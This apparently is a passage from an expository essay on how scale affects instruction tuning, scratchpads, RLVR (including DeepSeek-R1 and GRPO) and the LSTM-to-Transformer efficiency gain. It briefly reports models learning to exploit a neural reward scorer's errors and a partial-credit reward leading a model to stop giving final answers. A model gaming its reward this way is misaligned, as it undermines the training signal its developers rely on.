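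Sanh and colleagues suspected that the type of model explained the difference. LaMDA reads from left to right and learned by predicting the next token. T5 has one part that reads the whole input in both directions and another that writes the answer, and it learned mainly by filling in missing stretches of text. Wang, Roberts and colleagues compared such designs in models of 5 to 11 billion parameters in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022). Left-to-right models that predicted the next token did best before tuning, but models that had learned to fill in gaps did best after it. LaMDA was therefore the kind of model that benefits least from tuning. But BLOOM and OPT are the same kind, so the type of model can't fully explain the difference.

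They also suspected that the wording of the prompts mattered. T0's prompts, written by volunteers, were longer and more varied than FLAN's. In one, the user poses as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two questions are similar enough to merge. Adding more prompts per dataset improved T0 but had barely helped FLAN. Yet the table above shows that training on the original FLAN data took a 3-billion-parameter T5 well above guessing, so that data can be useful for small models.

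The amount of tuning and the choice of baseline also differed. Muennighoff and colleagues tuned BLOOM on 13 billion tokens, roughly 50 times as many as FLAN used. In FLAN's main comparison, the untuned LaMDA got the prompts OpenAI had used for GPT-3, because it handled plain instructions poorly. The untuned T5 and BLOOM got the same kind of instructions as the tuned models, and BLOOM scored close to guessing, which left it little room to get worse. If FLAN's size experiment also used the more favourable baseline, part of the apparent harm to small models came from a fairer comparison. Prompts can change scores substantially. T0's score on one sentence-completion dataset rose from 34% to 58% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions.

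None of these studies changed one ingredient at a time on LaMDA 8B, so they don't show which ingredient mattered most. They do show that the 68-billion-parameter threshold was specific to FLAN's recipe and that instruction tuning works on much smaller models. Instruction tuning looks more like an idea whose gain grows with scale, and people found early forms of it on small models. Longpre and colleagues' timeline starts in May 2020 with UnifiedQA, which put many question-answering datasets into a single format and used models of 110 to 340 million parameters.

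Instruction tuning may still depend partly on scale, because small models may benefit mostly from practice on related tasks, and only larger ones from the instructions themselves. In *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU*, Albalak, Shrivastava and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of training on many tasks from the effect of wording those tasks as instructions. They trained BART models of 139 and 406 million parameters on 40 dialogue tasks and tested them on six others. Training without instructions raised the larger model's accuracy on unseen classification tasks by a relative 80%, while adding instructions improved results by only about 2% on average. Wei and colleagues found that FLAN, at 137 billion parameters, did much worse when they removed the instructions from its training. One study of dialogue is weak evidence for this difference between small and large models.

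### Scratchpads

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write the intermediate steps of a computation before the answer, in text they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and then answers 86. The written steps help for the same reason a chain of thought does.

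They fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models learned to add with the scratchpad, while those trained on answers alone failed even at 1 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* puts the threshold for eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters and 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about twice the compute that Barnett counts for the experiments behind the Transformer. With the scratchpad, the models could also add some nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in their training, and the larger models did better.

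The toy model, in which a chain of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ, helps explain why training works at a smaller scale than prompting. Getting 95% of eight-digit sums right requires getting each column right about 99.4% of the time. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model must already be that reliable and must also work out the procedure from a few examples. Training can directly raise q, the probability of getting each step right. One column of an addition has only 200 possible cases (ten digits, ten digits, and a carry or no carry), and 100,000 sums would include each case a couple of thousand times on average. A model trained only on answers has to learn the whole sum at once, and there are quadrillions of possible eight-digit sums.

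Nye and colleagues also tested models on evaluating polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. A model with 137 billion parameters got 8.8% right when prompted with four ordinary examples and 20.1% when the examples included a scratchpad. After fine-tuning, a model with 8 billion parameters got 31.8% right without a scratchpad and 50.7% with one. Fine-tuning therefore more than made up for having a seventeenth of the parameters.

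Fine-tuning also teaches a model the expected output format. When researchers prompted the largest model in the scratchpad experiments to trace short Python programs line by line, it scored about zero because it kept using the wrong name for the final variable. It scored 26.5% when they accepted that name, and 41.5% after fine-tuning.

But scratchpad training needs enough examples. Trained on human-written programs for only 374 problems, the 137-billion-parameter model predicted the output correctly for 5% of test problems with a scratchpad and 10% without. Adding programs that the model had generated itself improved the scratchpad results considerably, so the first result alone doesn't show that scratchpads do harm at that size.

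The gap between 40 million parameters for scratchpads and 68 billion for chain-of-thought prompting on LaMDA exaggerates the advantage of training, because column addition is much easier than a word problem. The 40-million-parameter model also learned only addition, while a large model can use a chain of thought on a new kind of problem after seeing a few examples. Training reduced the model size needed but required a new dataset for every task.

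### A list of thresholds

Jason Wei, first author of both the FLAN and the chain-of-thought papers, has collected reports of abilities that appear only in larger models. His *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 125 tasks and 12 techniques. The table lists the techniques with the training compute from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

| Technique | Smallest model reported to benefit | Training compute (FLOP) |
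|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad, eight-digit addition | LaMDA 40M | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Checking facts against supplied evidence | Gopher 7B | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Combining answers from several prompts | GPT-Neo 6B | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Storing a searchable document collection in the parameters | T5 11B | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Instruction tuning | LaMDA 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought, mathematical word problems | LaMDA 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ |
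| Majority vote over several chains of thought | LaMDA 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | Anthropic 52B | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought in several languages | PaLM 62B | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Splitting a problem into easier ones | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought without examples | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Adding explanations to examples | Gopher 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ |

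The thresholds span a factor of about 5,600 in compute. At the growth rate of 4.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues cite, compute for the largest training runs would take about six years to grow that much. The thresholds are coarse because each comes from the smallest model in one family that showed a benefit. Three techniques share the LaMDA 68B entry, and the next smaller LaMDA model in the FLAN experiment had 8 billion parameters, so their true thresholds could differ a great deal. The instruction tuning entry gives FLAN's figure, although *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* also mentions that T0 achieved similar results at 11 billion parameters.

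A technique qualifies for the list only if it gave no benefit or did harm on smaller models. This excludes techniques that help at every size, help only small models, or have never worked. Wei asked readers to send in examples he had missed, but those would be more techniques of the same kind, so we can't use the list to estimate what share of useful ideas need large models, however long it grows.

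## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Prompting and scratchpads rely on worked solutions for the model to follow. RLVR, which rewards a model's own correct attempts, needs only problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very large model this way, and reports that the method failed on two smaller ones.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

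DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts base model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on problems from mathematics, programming and logic, and prompted it only to give some reasoning followed by an answer. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could find for itself.

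At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. A program compared mathematics answers with the known ones and ran test cases on code. Solutions earned one reward for being correct and another, of equal weight, for following the requested layout. DeepSeek chose to score solutions with simple rules rather than a neural network because models in long training runs learn to exploit a neural network's scoring errors.

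Training then compares each solution with the others in its group of 16. If solution i earned reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes every token in a solution more likely if the solution has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving aside the reward for layout. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each of them has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others have −0.26, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does not take into account how a solution reached its answer, so a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number gets the same reward as a sound one.

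Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions. Its score on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American high-school contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common as it reviewed its own work.

DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, from the same base. R1 was trained on thousands of readable examples before reinforcement learning and about 800,000 more samples after it. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, barely more than R1-Zero, so reinforcement learning without the added examples was already enough for contest mathematics.

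### Why a weak model learns nothing

If all 16 solutions to a problem are wrong, each has exactly the average reward and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show that the rewards for such a problem then contribute nothing to the update. The same is true if all 16 are right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a group contains both right and wrong answers with probability

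1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶

The last column of the table applies this to R1-Zero's batches of 32 problems.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups with at least one success | Groups with both right and wrong answers | Useful problems per batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 81% | 26 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 32 |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 81% | 26 |

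At a success rate of 0.1%, about 60% of batches would be wasted because none of their 512 solutions would be correct. V3-Base started much higher, at 15.6% on AIME. If every problem had been equally hard for it, 93% of groups would have contained at least one correct solution.

More sampling can make up for a weak model. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of including a success. At a success rate of 0.1%, the group needs about 1,700 attempts for the same chance. The weaker model could still learn something, but each useful problem would take about a hundred times as many attempts. The threshold for RLVR therefore depends partly on the compute available for sampling.

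An average success rate can also mislead. Suppose a model averages 1% because it solves one problem in 20 a fifth of the time and never solves the others. About 5% of groups contain a success if the problems are chosen at random, but 97% do if only the solvable problems are used. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) selects training problems in this way, keeping only those that the model gets right between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. On a set of graph puzzles, the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters never succeeded in 16 attempts, so the paper used only larger models there, although the same small models had plenty of mathematics problems to learn from.

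Pretraining makes the first successes possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to write 100 tokens, almost all of them nonsense. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the board game Go, which programs have learned from scratch by reinforcement learning. A language model has far more possible moves, and it gets rewards only because pretraining has already made sensible text likely.

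### The models on which DeepSeek failed

*DeepSeek-R1* briefly describes the company's early failures under the heading "The importance of base checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models: a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 7 billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. DeepSeek judged progress mainly on AIME, and neither model improved meaningfully. As their solutions got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra length to reason more accurately.

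DeepSeek then moved to a dense model with 32 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 230 billion and 671 billion. Reinforcement learning alone brought substantial gains on these models. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and advised researchers who want to test the method from scratch to use sufficiently large and expressive models.

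This is good evidence that a competent team can try RLVR on a small model without success, but weaker evidence for a threshold between 16 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek gives no scores for the failed runs and does not say how long they lasted or what text the models had seen in pretraining. AIME is also hard for a 7-billion-parameter model, which might have improved on easier problems without scoring higher on AIME. Groups in which every solution fails may not fully explain the result, because the repetition in long solutions is a separate problem, similar to the rambling of small models in the early chain-of-thought experiments.

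Another result in the same publication is hard to reconcile with a rule about size. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for about 10,000 updates. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek ran this experiment to rule out the possibility that base models had learned long reasoning from text written by earlier reasoning models. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1.

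One 7-billion-parameter model learned from RLVR and another did not. The successful one had already been trained on mathematics, which suggests that a base model's training data matters as well as its size.

At 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning worked without any such specialisation. After more than 10,000 training steps, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on solutions from R1, a larger model. This is a form of distillation, which lets a small model benefit from the scale of a large one.

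### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek reports that R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, training R1 itself took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000.

All of this was in addition to the compute for V3-Base. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives about 2.66 million H800 hours for pretraining. The reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5.5% as many hours, but only a company that already had the base model could do it with so little compute. Even that share is high for a technique applied after pretraining, since Davidson and colleagues put most of them at under 1%.

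The figure also leaves out the search for a working recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions preparatory experiments on older A100 chips with a model of about 30 billion parameters, whose promising results gave the team the confidence to scale up. The cost table omits these experiments, the failed runs on the 7- and 16-billion-parameter models, the run on the 230-billion-parameter model, and the abandoned attempts to reward individual reasoning steps. It also omits salaries. The run on Qwen2.5-32B may not have been much cheaper than R1-Zero. It had a similar number of steps and the same number of solutions per step, and it used 32 billion parameters per token compared with V3-Base's 37 billion, though shorter solutions would have lowered the cost.

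The $294,000 is therefore the cost of repeating R1's final training for somebody who already had V3-Base and knew what to do. Inventing the method cost DeepSeek more, but the published figures don't show how much more.

### Size with the training text held constant

Comparing Qwen2.5 models of different sizes gives some idea of the effect of size, because they come from one developer and one generation and were probably trained on much the same text. Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, trained four of them with ordinary RLVR and with two label-free methods, which don't use the correct answers. One takes the most common answer in each group as correct, and the other rewards the model for being confident. The table shows scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

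| Model | Before (%) | RLVR with correct answers (%) | Majority answer (%) | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

Training on the majority answer worked almost as well as training on the correct answers at 7 billion parameters, but it destroyed the half-billion-parameter model's ability to solve these problems. Roy and colleagues found that the smallest model's groups often contained no correct solution early in training. Ordinary RLVR ignores such a group, but the majority method reinforces one of the wrong answers. Label-free training therefore needs a stronger base model, one that produces the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

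RLVR with correct answers raised the half-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 by about 10 points. Its score fell on two other tests, from 26.4% to 25.1% on the GSM8K word problems and by more than four points on a set of graduate-level science questions. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on both.

The largest gain in the table, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rise from 3.8% to 57.4% on MATH-500, is probably the least impressive. Before training, the model scored far below the one a third of its size on that test, yet it solved 55% of GSM8K. It could evidently do some mathematics, so its low MATH-500 score most likely reflects answers that the scoring program could not read. Part of the gain would then come from learning to format answers, which is useful but is little evidence that RLVR can teach a small model to reason.

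Roy and colleagues also got the smallest model to improve without giving it any correct answers. They started it on easy problems, moved gradually to harder ones, added synthetic problems of known difficulty and ignored any group in which no two solutions agreed. It reached 32.8% on MATH-500, almost as high as with correct answers, and rose to 32.9% on GSM8K. The model's size and pretraining were unchanged, so its earlier collapse was partly due to the training recipe, as it was with FLAN.

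### Content with the compute held constant

Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen with Meta's Llama. They made the task harder than usual by training on very few problems, giving wrong answers for some of them, or using rewards that the model generated itself. In the test with the least data, each model trained on eight mathematics problems. The table adds estimates of pretraining compute, based on the usual formula and their token counts.

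| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP, approximate) | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on hard science questions (points) | Step at which the training reward levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 32.1 | 7.0 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 29.7 | 10.5 | 302 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.6 × 10²³ | 10.8 | 3.9 | 55 |

Llama has twice the parameters of either Qwen model and took about as much compute to pretrain, but it gained much less. It learned the eight training problems faster than the Qwen models did. Rahman and colleagues found that its reasoning often didn't support its answers, and they concluded that it was memorising the answers. Llama's solutions stayed more diverse than Qwen's throughout training, so lack of variety was not the problem.

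The comparison is imperfect because the Llama model had already had instruction tuning, while the Qwen models were base models with more to gain from learning how to present an answer. The base version of Llama wasn't used because it didn't reliably follow the required format. This mismatch could account for some of the difference on MATH-500, but it can't easily explain why Llama needed at least 512 training problems to improve meaningfully, while Qwen did nearly as well with eight as with 2,048.

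A comparison within Qwen is a better control. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved much more like Llama. Its reward levelled off earlier than on mathematics, and it stopped generalising well once half the training answers were wrong. The model comes from the same developer as the Qwen models in the table and is larger than they are, so the difference is most likely due to its limited exposure to such puzzles in pretraining.

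To supply what Llama lacked, Rahman and colleagues then continued pretraining the 3-billion-parameter base model on mathematical text and fine-tuned it on solutions that included explicit reasoning. Reinforcement learning then worked in all three settings where Llama had failed. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not help. The extra pretraining strengthened the effect but could not replace the examples of reasoning.

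Llama had the same number of parameters before and after this treatment, so it must already have been large enough. Size still matters, as the Qwen2.5 series shows, but it seems to matter mainly because larger models produce correct, properly reasoned solutions more often. Suitable training text can have the same effect. A model's success rate on the training problems and the soundness of its reasoning are therefore a better guide than its parameter count to whether RLVR will work. They also explain how one of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter models could fail while another succeeded.

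If somebody had prepared the right text, the threshold could have been lower than the models of the time suggest, so the idea might have worked earlier. But explicit reasoning for thousands of problems was much harder to obtain before strong reasoning models could write it.

### Below one billion parameters

The smallest model with a clear success so far is Qwen3.5-0.8B. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) trained it to search Wikipedia to answer questions that require several linked facts. The model writes a query, reads the passages it gets back, and can search again before it answers. Earlier researchers had found pure reinforcement learning too unstable to teach this to models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and had needed a larger teacher model.

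Jayadas and colleagues used no teacher during training. Their best run raised the average share of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks from 9.2% to 35.2%. The model had not trained on six of the seven. A full run cost about $120 to $140 in rented computing.

The choice of reward made a large difference. If the model had a 9.2% chance of answering each question exactly right, only about 38% of groups of five attempts would contain an exactly correct answer. Jayadas and colleagues therefore also tried a reward that gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "Queen Elizabeth II" and the model writes "Elizabeth", it earns 0 under the exact-match reward but 0.5 under the partial-credit reward. A group of imperfect answers can then still contain better and worse ones, which is all GRPO needs. Partial credit beat the exact-match reward for all three random seeds,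 even when the test counted only exact matches.

Partial credit provides the missing signal without a larger model, but it works only where a wrong answer can be nearly right. On an AIME problem, sharing digits with the correct answer is little evidence that the model's solution was on the right track. Partial credit has also backfired in larger models. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of models with 3 billion or more parameters in which a similar reward led the model to stop giving final answers.

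Two details make the result less impressive for such a small model. Qwen3.5-0.8B had already been trained further after pretraining and could write out its reasoning before RLVR began, so the experiment doesn't show that RLVR works on a raw base model of that size. Jayadas and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report, which probably inflates its score slightly. But the 26-point gain is too large for checkpoint selection to explain, and it rules out a general threshold of several billion parameters for RLVR to work on current-generation models.

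### Whether RLVR adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose RLVR raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 50%. Pass@1 rises fiftyfold, but the base model already had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If RLVR taught the model to solve new problems, pass@256 should rise as well.

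One study compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on competition mathematics over one training run.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt (%) | Training problems, 256 attempts (%) | New problems, 1 attempt (%) | New problems, 256 attempts (%) |
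|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After training, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a new problem at the first attempt. But when given 256 attempts, it solved a share of the 821 new problems about 5 percentage points lower than before training. Reinforcing the solutions a model finds most often seems to make it less likely to find the rare ones. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found similar results. With one attempt, the models trained with each algorithm scored more than 40 points below what the base model achieved with 256.

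Pass@k counts a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. This is a serious problem on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting any given problem right within 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. They could judge six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved, and five of these had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

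Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) based a reply on this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and a version of that model trained with RLVR. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is stronger because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended.

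The difference was much smaller on two easier sets of mathematics problems, where the base model soon found correct solutions anyway. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The two groups' findings on AIME are hard to reconcile because both approaches require only one valid solution per problem. Yue and colleagues used human readers but checked very few problems. Wen and colleagues covered far more solutions by having an 8-billion-parameter model judge each one several times, but that model can accept invalid solutions and reject valid ones.

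Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that the original model also overtook the trained one on programming problems as attempts increased. In a sample of about 50 problems, the trained model solved one that the original had not and failed four that the original had solved. Lucky answers therefore can't explain the whole pattern. Wen and colleagues cite a different trained model that kept its advantage on programming problems as attempts increased, so the pattern may not hold for every training recipe.

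The length of training may matter too. The run in the table used about 460,000 solutions, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero generated. None of the models in the main comparison had more than 32 billion parameters. The results show what RLVR usually did for medium-sized models in 2025, but not whether a much longer run on a much larger model could go further.

### How much each answer leaves to the base model

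If Yue and colleagues are right, RLVR only makes a base model more reliable at producing solutions it already finds occasionally. It could not have turned an early model into a good reasoner, however long the training ran. Much of the benefit would also have existed in base models before anyone trained them this way. Qwen2.5-7B could solve 69% of the new competition problems in 256 attempts, although without a checker nobody could have told which of its answers were right.

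Wen and colleagues allow RLVR to do more, but their argument still requires a base model that sometimes succeeds. They assume that correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share p of the model's chains of thought is correct and groups are large, the average advantage of a correct chain is

p-dependent advantage = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

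where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, a correct chain has an average advantage of 1.87 and a faulty one −0.21, so training favours sound reasoning even though it checks only answers. If faulty reasoning reaches the right answer half the time, the advantage of a correct chain drops to 0.72. And if no attempt succeeds, σ is zero and the result doesn't apply. On this account a weak base model delays or prevents the start of learning, but it doesn't fix where learning ends.

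Cai and colleagues tried to directly raise the ceiling on what a model can solve. They gave each of five models (7 or 8 billion parameters) 256 attempts at every training problem and recorded which attempt first succeeded. For each model, they picked ten problems it had barely solved and ten just beyond its reach, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions. They then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems near the limit of its ability, and ran the whole cycle three times.

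Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, averaged across the models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found therefore comes from training a model only on its own attempts, and a small number of outside solutions can raise that ceiling. Yue and colleagues had seen a similar effect when a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions surpassed its base model at every number of attempts.

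But those solutions have to come from a teacher that can already solve problems the student can't. When the teacher is a larger model, the student's progress still depends on scale that somebody else paid for.

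## From recurrent networks to the Transformer

Chain-of-thought prompting, instruction tuning and RLVR all start from a trained base model, whereas the Transformer is the design of the base model itself. Researchers can compare it with the recurrent networks it replaced by training both at any size they can afford. They can then measure more exactly how much of an idea's value comes from scale, although the affordable sizes are very small.

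### How the two designs read text

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, a fixed-length list of numbers called the state. After each token it combines the old state with the new token to get the next state, and it predicts the following token from that. Early recurrent networks lost information quickly because every step overwrote the whole state. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997, adds a memory c that changes only in part at each step:

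cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

Here gₜ is new information from token t, and the gates fₜ and iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each token. Where fₜ is close to 1 and iₜ is close to 0, the memory stays almost unchanged. In the sentence "The keys that my brother left in the car are missing," an LSTM can predict "are" instead of "is" if it stores the plural at "keys" and preserves it through "brother" and "car". But everything the network might use later has to fit into the same fixed-length list.

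A Transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token, and each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. The model computes a query for the current token and scores each token so far by comparing the query with that token's key. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the information stored with those tokens. If "keys" gets a weight of 0.9 just before the verb, most of the information comes from that word, however far back it is. The model repeats this in several layers.

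A Transformer can process every position in a text at once during training, because the whole text is already available, while an LSTM has to process the positions in order. The Transformer suits modern chips much better, because they get their speed from doing many operations in parallel. FLOP counts leave out this advantage, so the comparisons below probably understate how much switching to the Transformer helped in practice. A drawback is that the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

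### A gain that small models don't show

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the sizes, training data and losses of published models to estimate how fast algorithms had improved. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain implied for 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000 and investigated where it came from.

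They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component from a working system to see how much worse it gets. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older one. After each swap, they retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

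| Modern component | Older component | Gain from the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main operation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| Adam training algorithm | SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of rescaling | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

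None of these changes comes close to explaining a factor of 22,000, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four of the changes reversed. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the whole move from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product of the separate gains is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run far worse than a Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate the new engine's contribution.

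The size of this shortfall depends on the method of measurement. Curves fitted to many runs give 1.33 and 7.9. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, so the four changes in the retro Transformer may overlap only a little. With either method, the LSTM comparison falls far short of 21.7.

Gundlach and colleagues then surveyed improvements they had not tested. Mixture-of-experts designs were worth at most a factor of 2, and one study found that a poor choice of tokens could raise training costs by 68%. They estimate that all the untested improvements together contribute less than a factor of 10. The ablations also gave less than a factor of 10, so the combined gain at small scale is under 100, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

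### The gain as a function of compute

The missing factor could come from gains that are small in small models and large in large ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. All the models trained on the same web text with the same tokens, and the researchers searched for good learning rates separately for each design. They also turned off the LSTM's dropout, a precaution against memorising small datasets, which improved one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They used a single layer in the LSTM because a two-layer version did worse.

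No model can predict text perfectly, because the next word is partly a matter of chance. Gundlach and colleagues put this floor at a loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to what remains above it:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. The exponents matter most because they make the gap between the Transformer and the LSTM widen as compute grows. Ten times the compute cuts the Transformer's remaining loss by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%.

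Solving for C gives the compute each design needs to reach a given loss. A loss of 5.3 is 3.4 above the floor, so the Transformer needs (86.2/3.4)^(1/0.093) FLOP and the LSTM needs (39.7/3.4)^(1/0.067) FLOP. For a loss of 4.4, which is 2.5 above the floor, 2.5 replaces 3.4 in both expressions.

| Loss | Above the floor | Transformer compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
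| 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 4.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 25 |

Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9 and 29. The difference is probably due to rounding, since using an exponent of 0.0667 for the LSTM instead of 0.067 gives ratios of 8 and 30. This small change moves the answer by a fifth, which suggests that estimates further from the data would be less reliable.

The gain function f(C) gives this ratio for every level of compute. Setting the LSTM's loss at C equal to the Transformer's loss at C/f(C) and solving for f gives

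f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. If the two exponents had been equal, the exponent on C would have been zero and the gain would have been the same at every scale.

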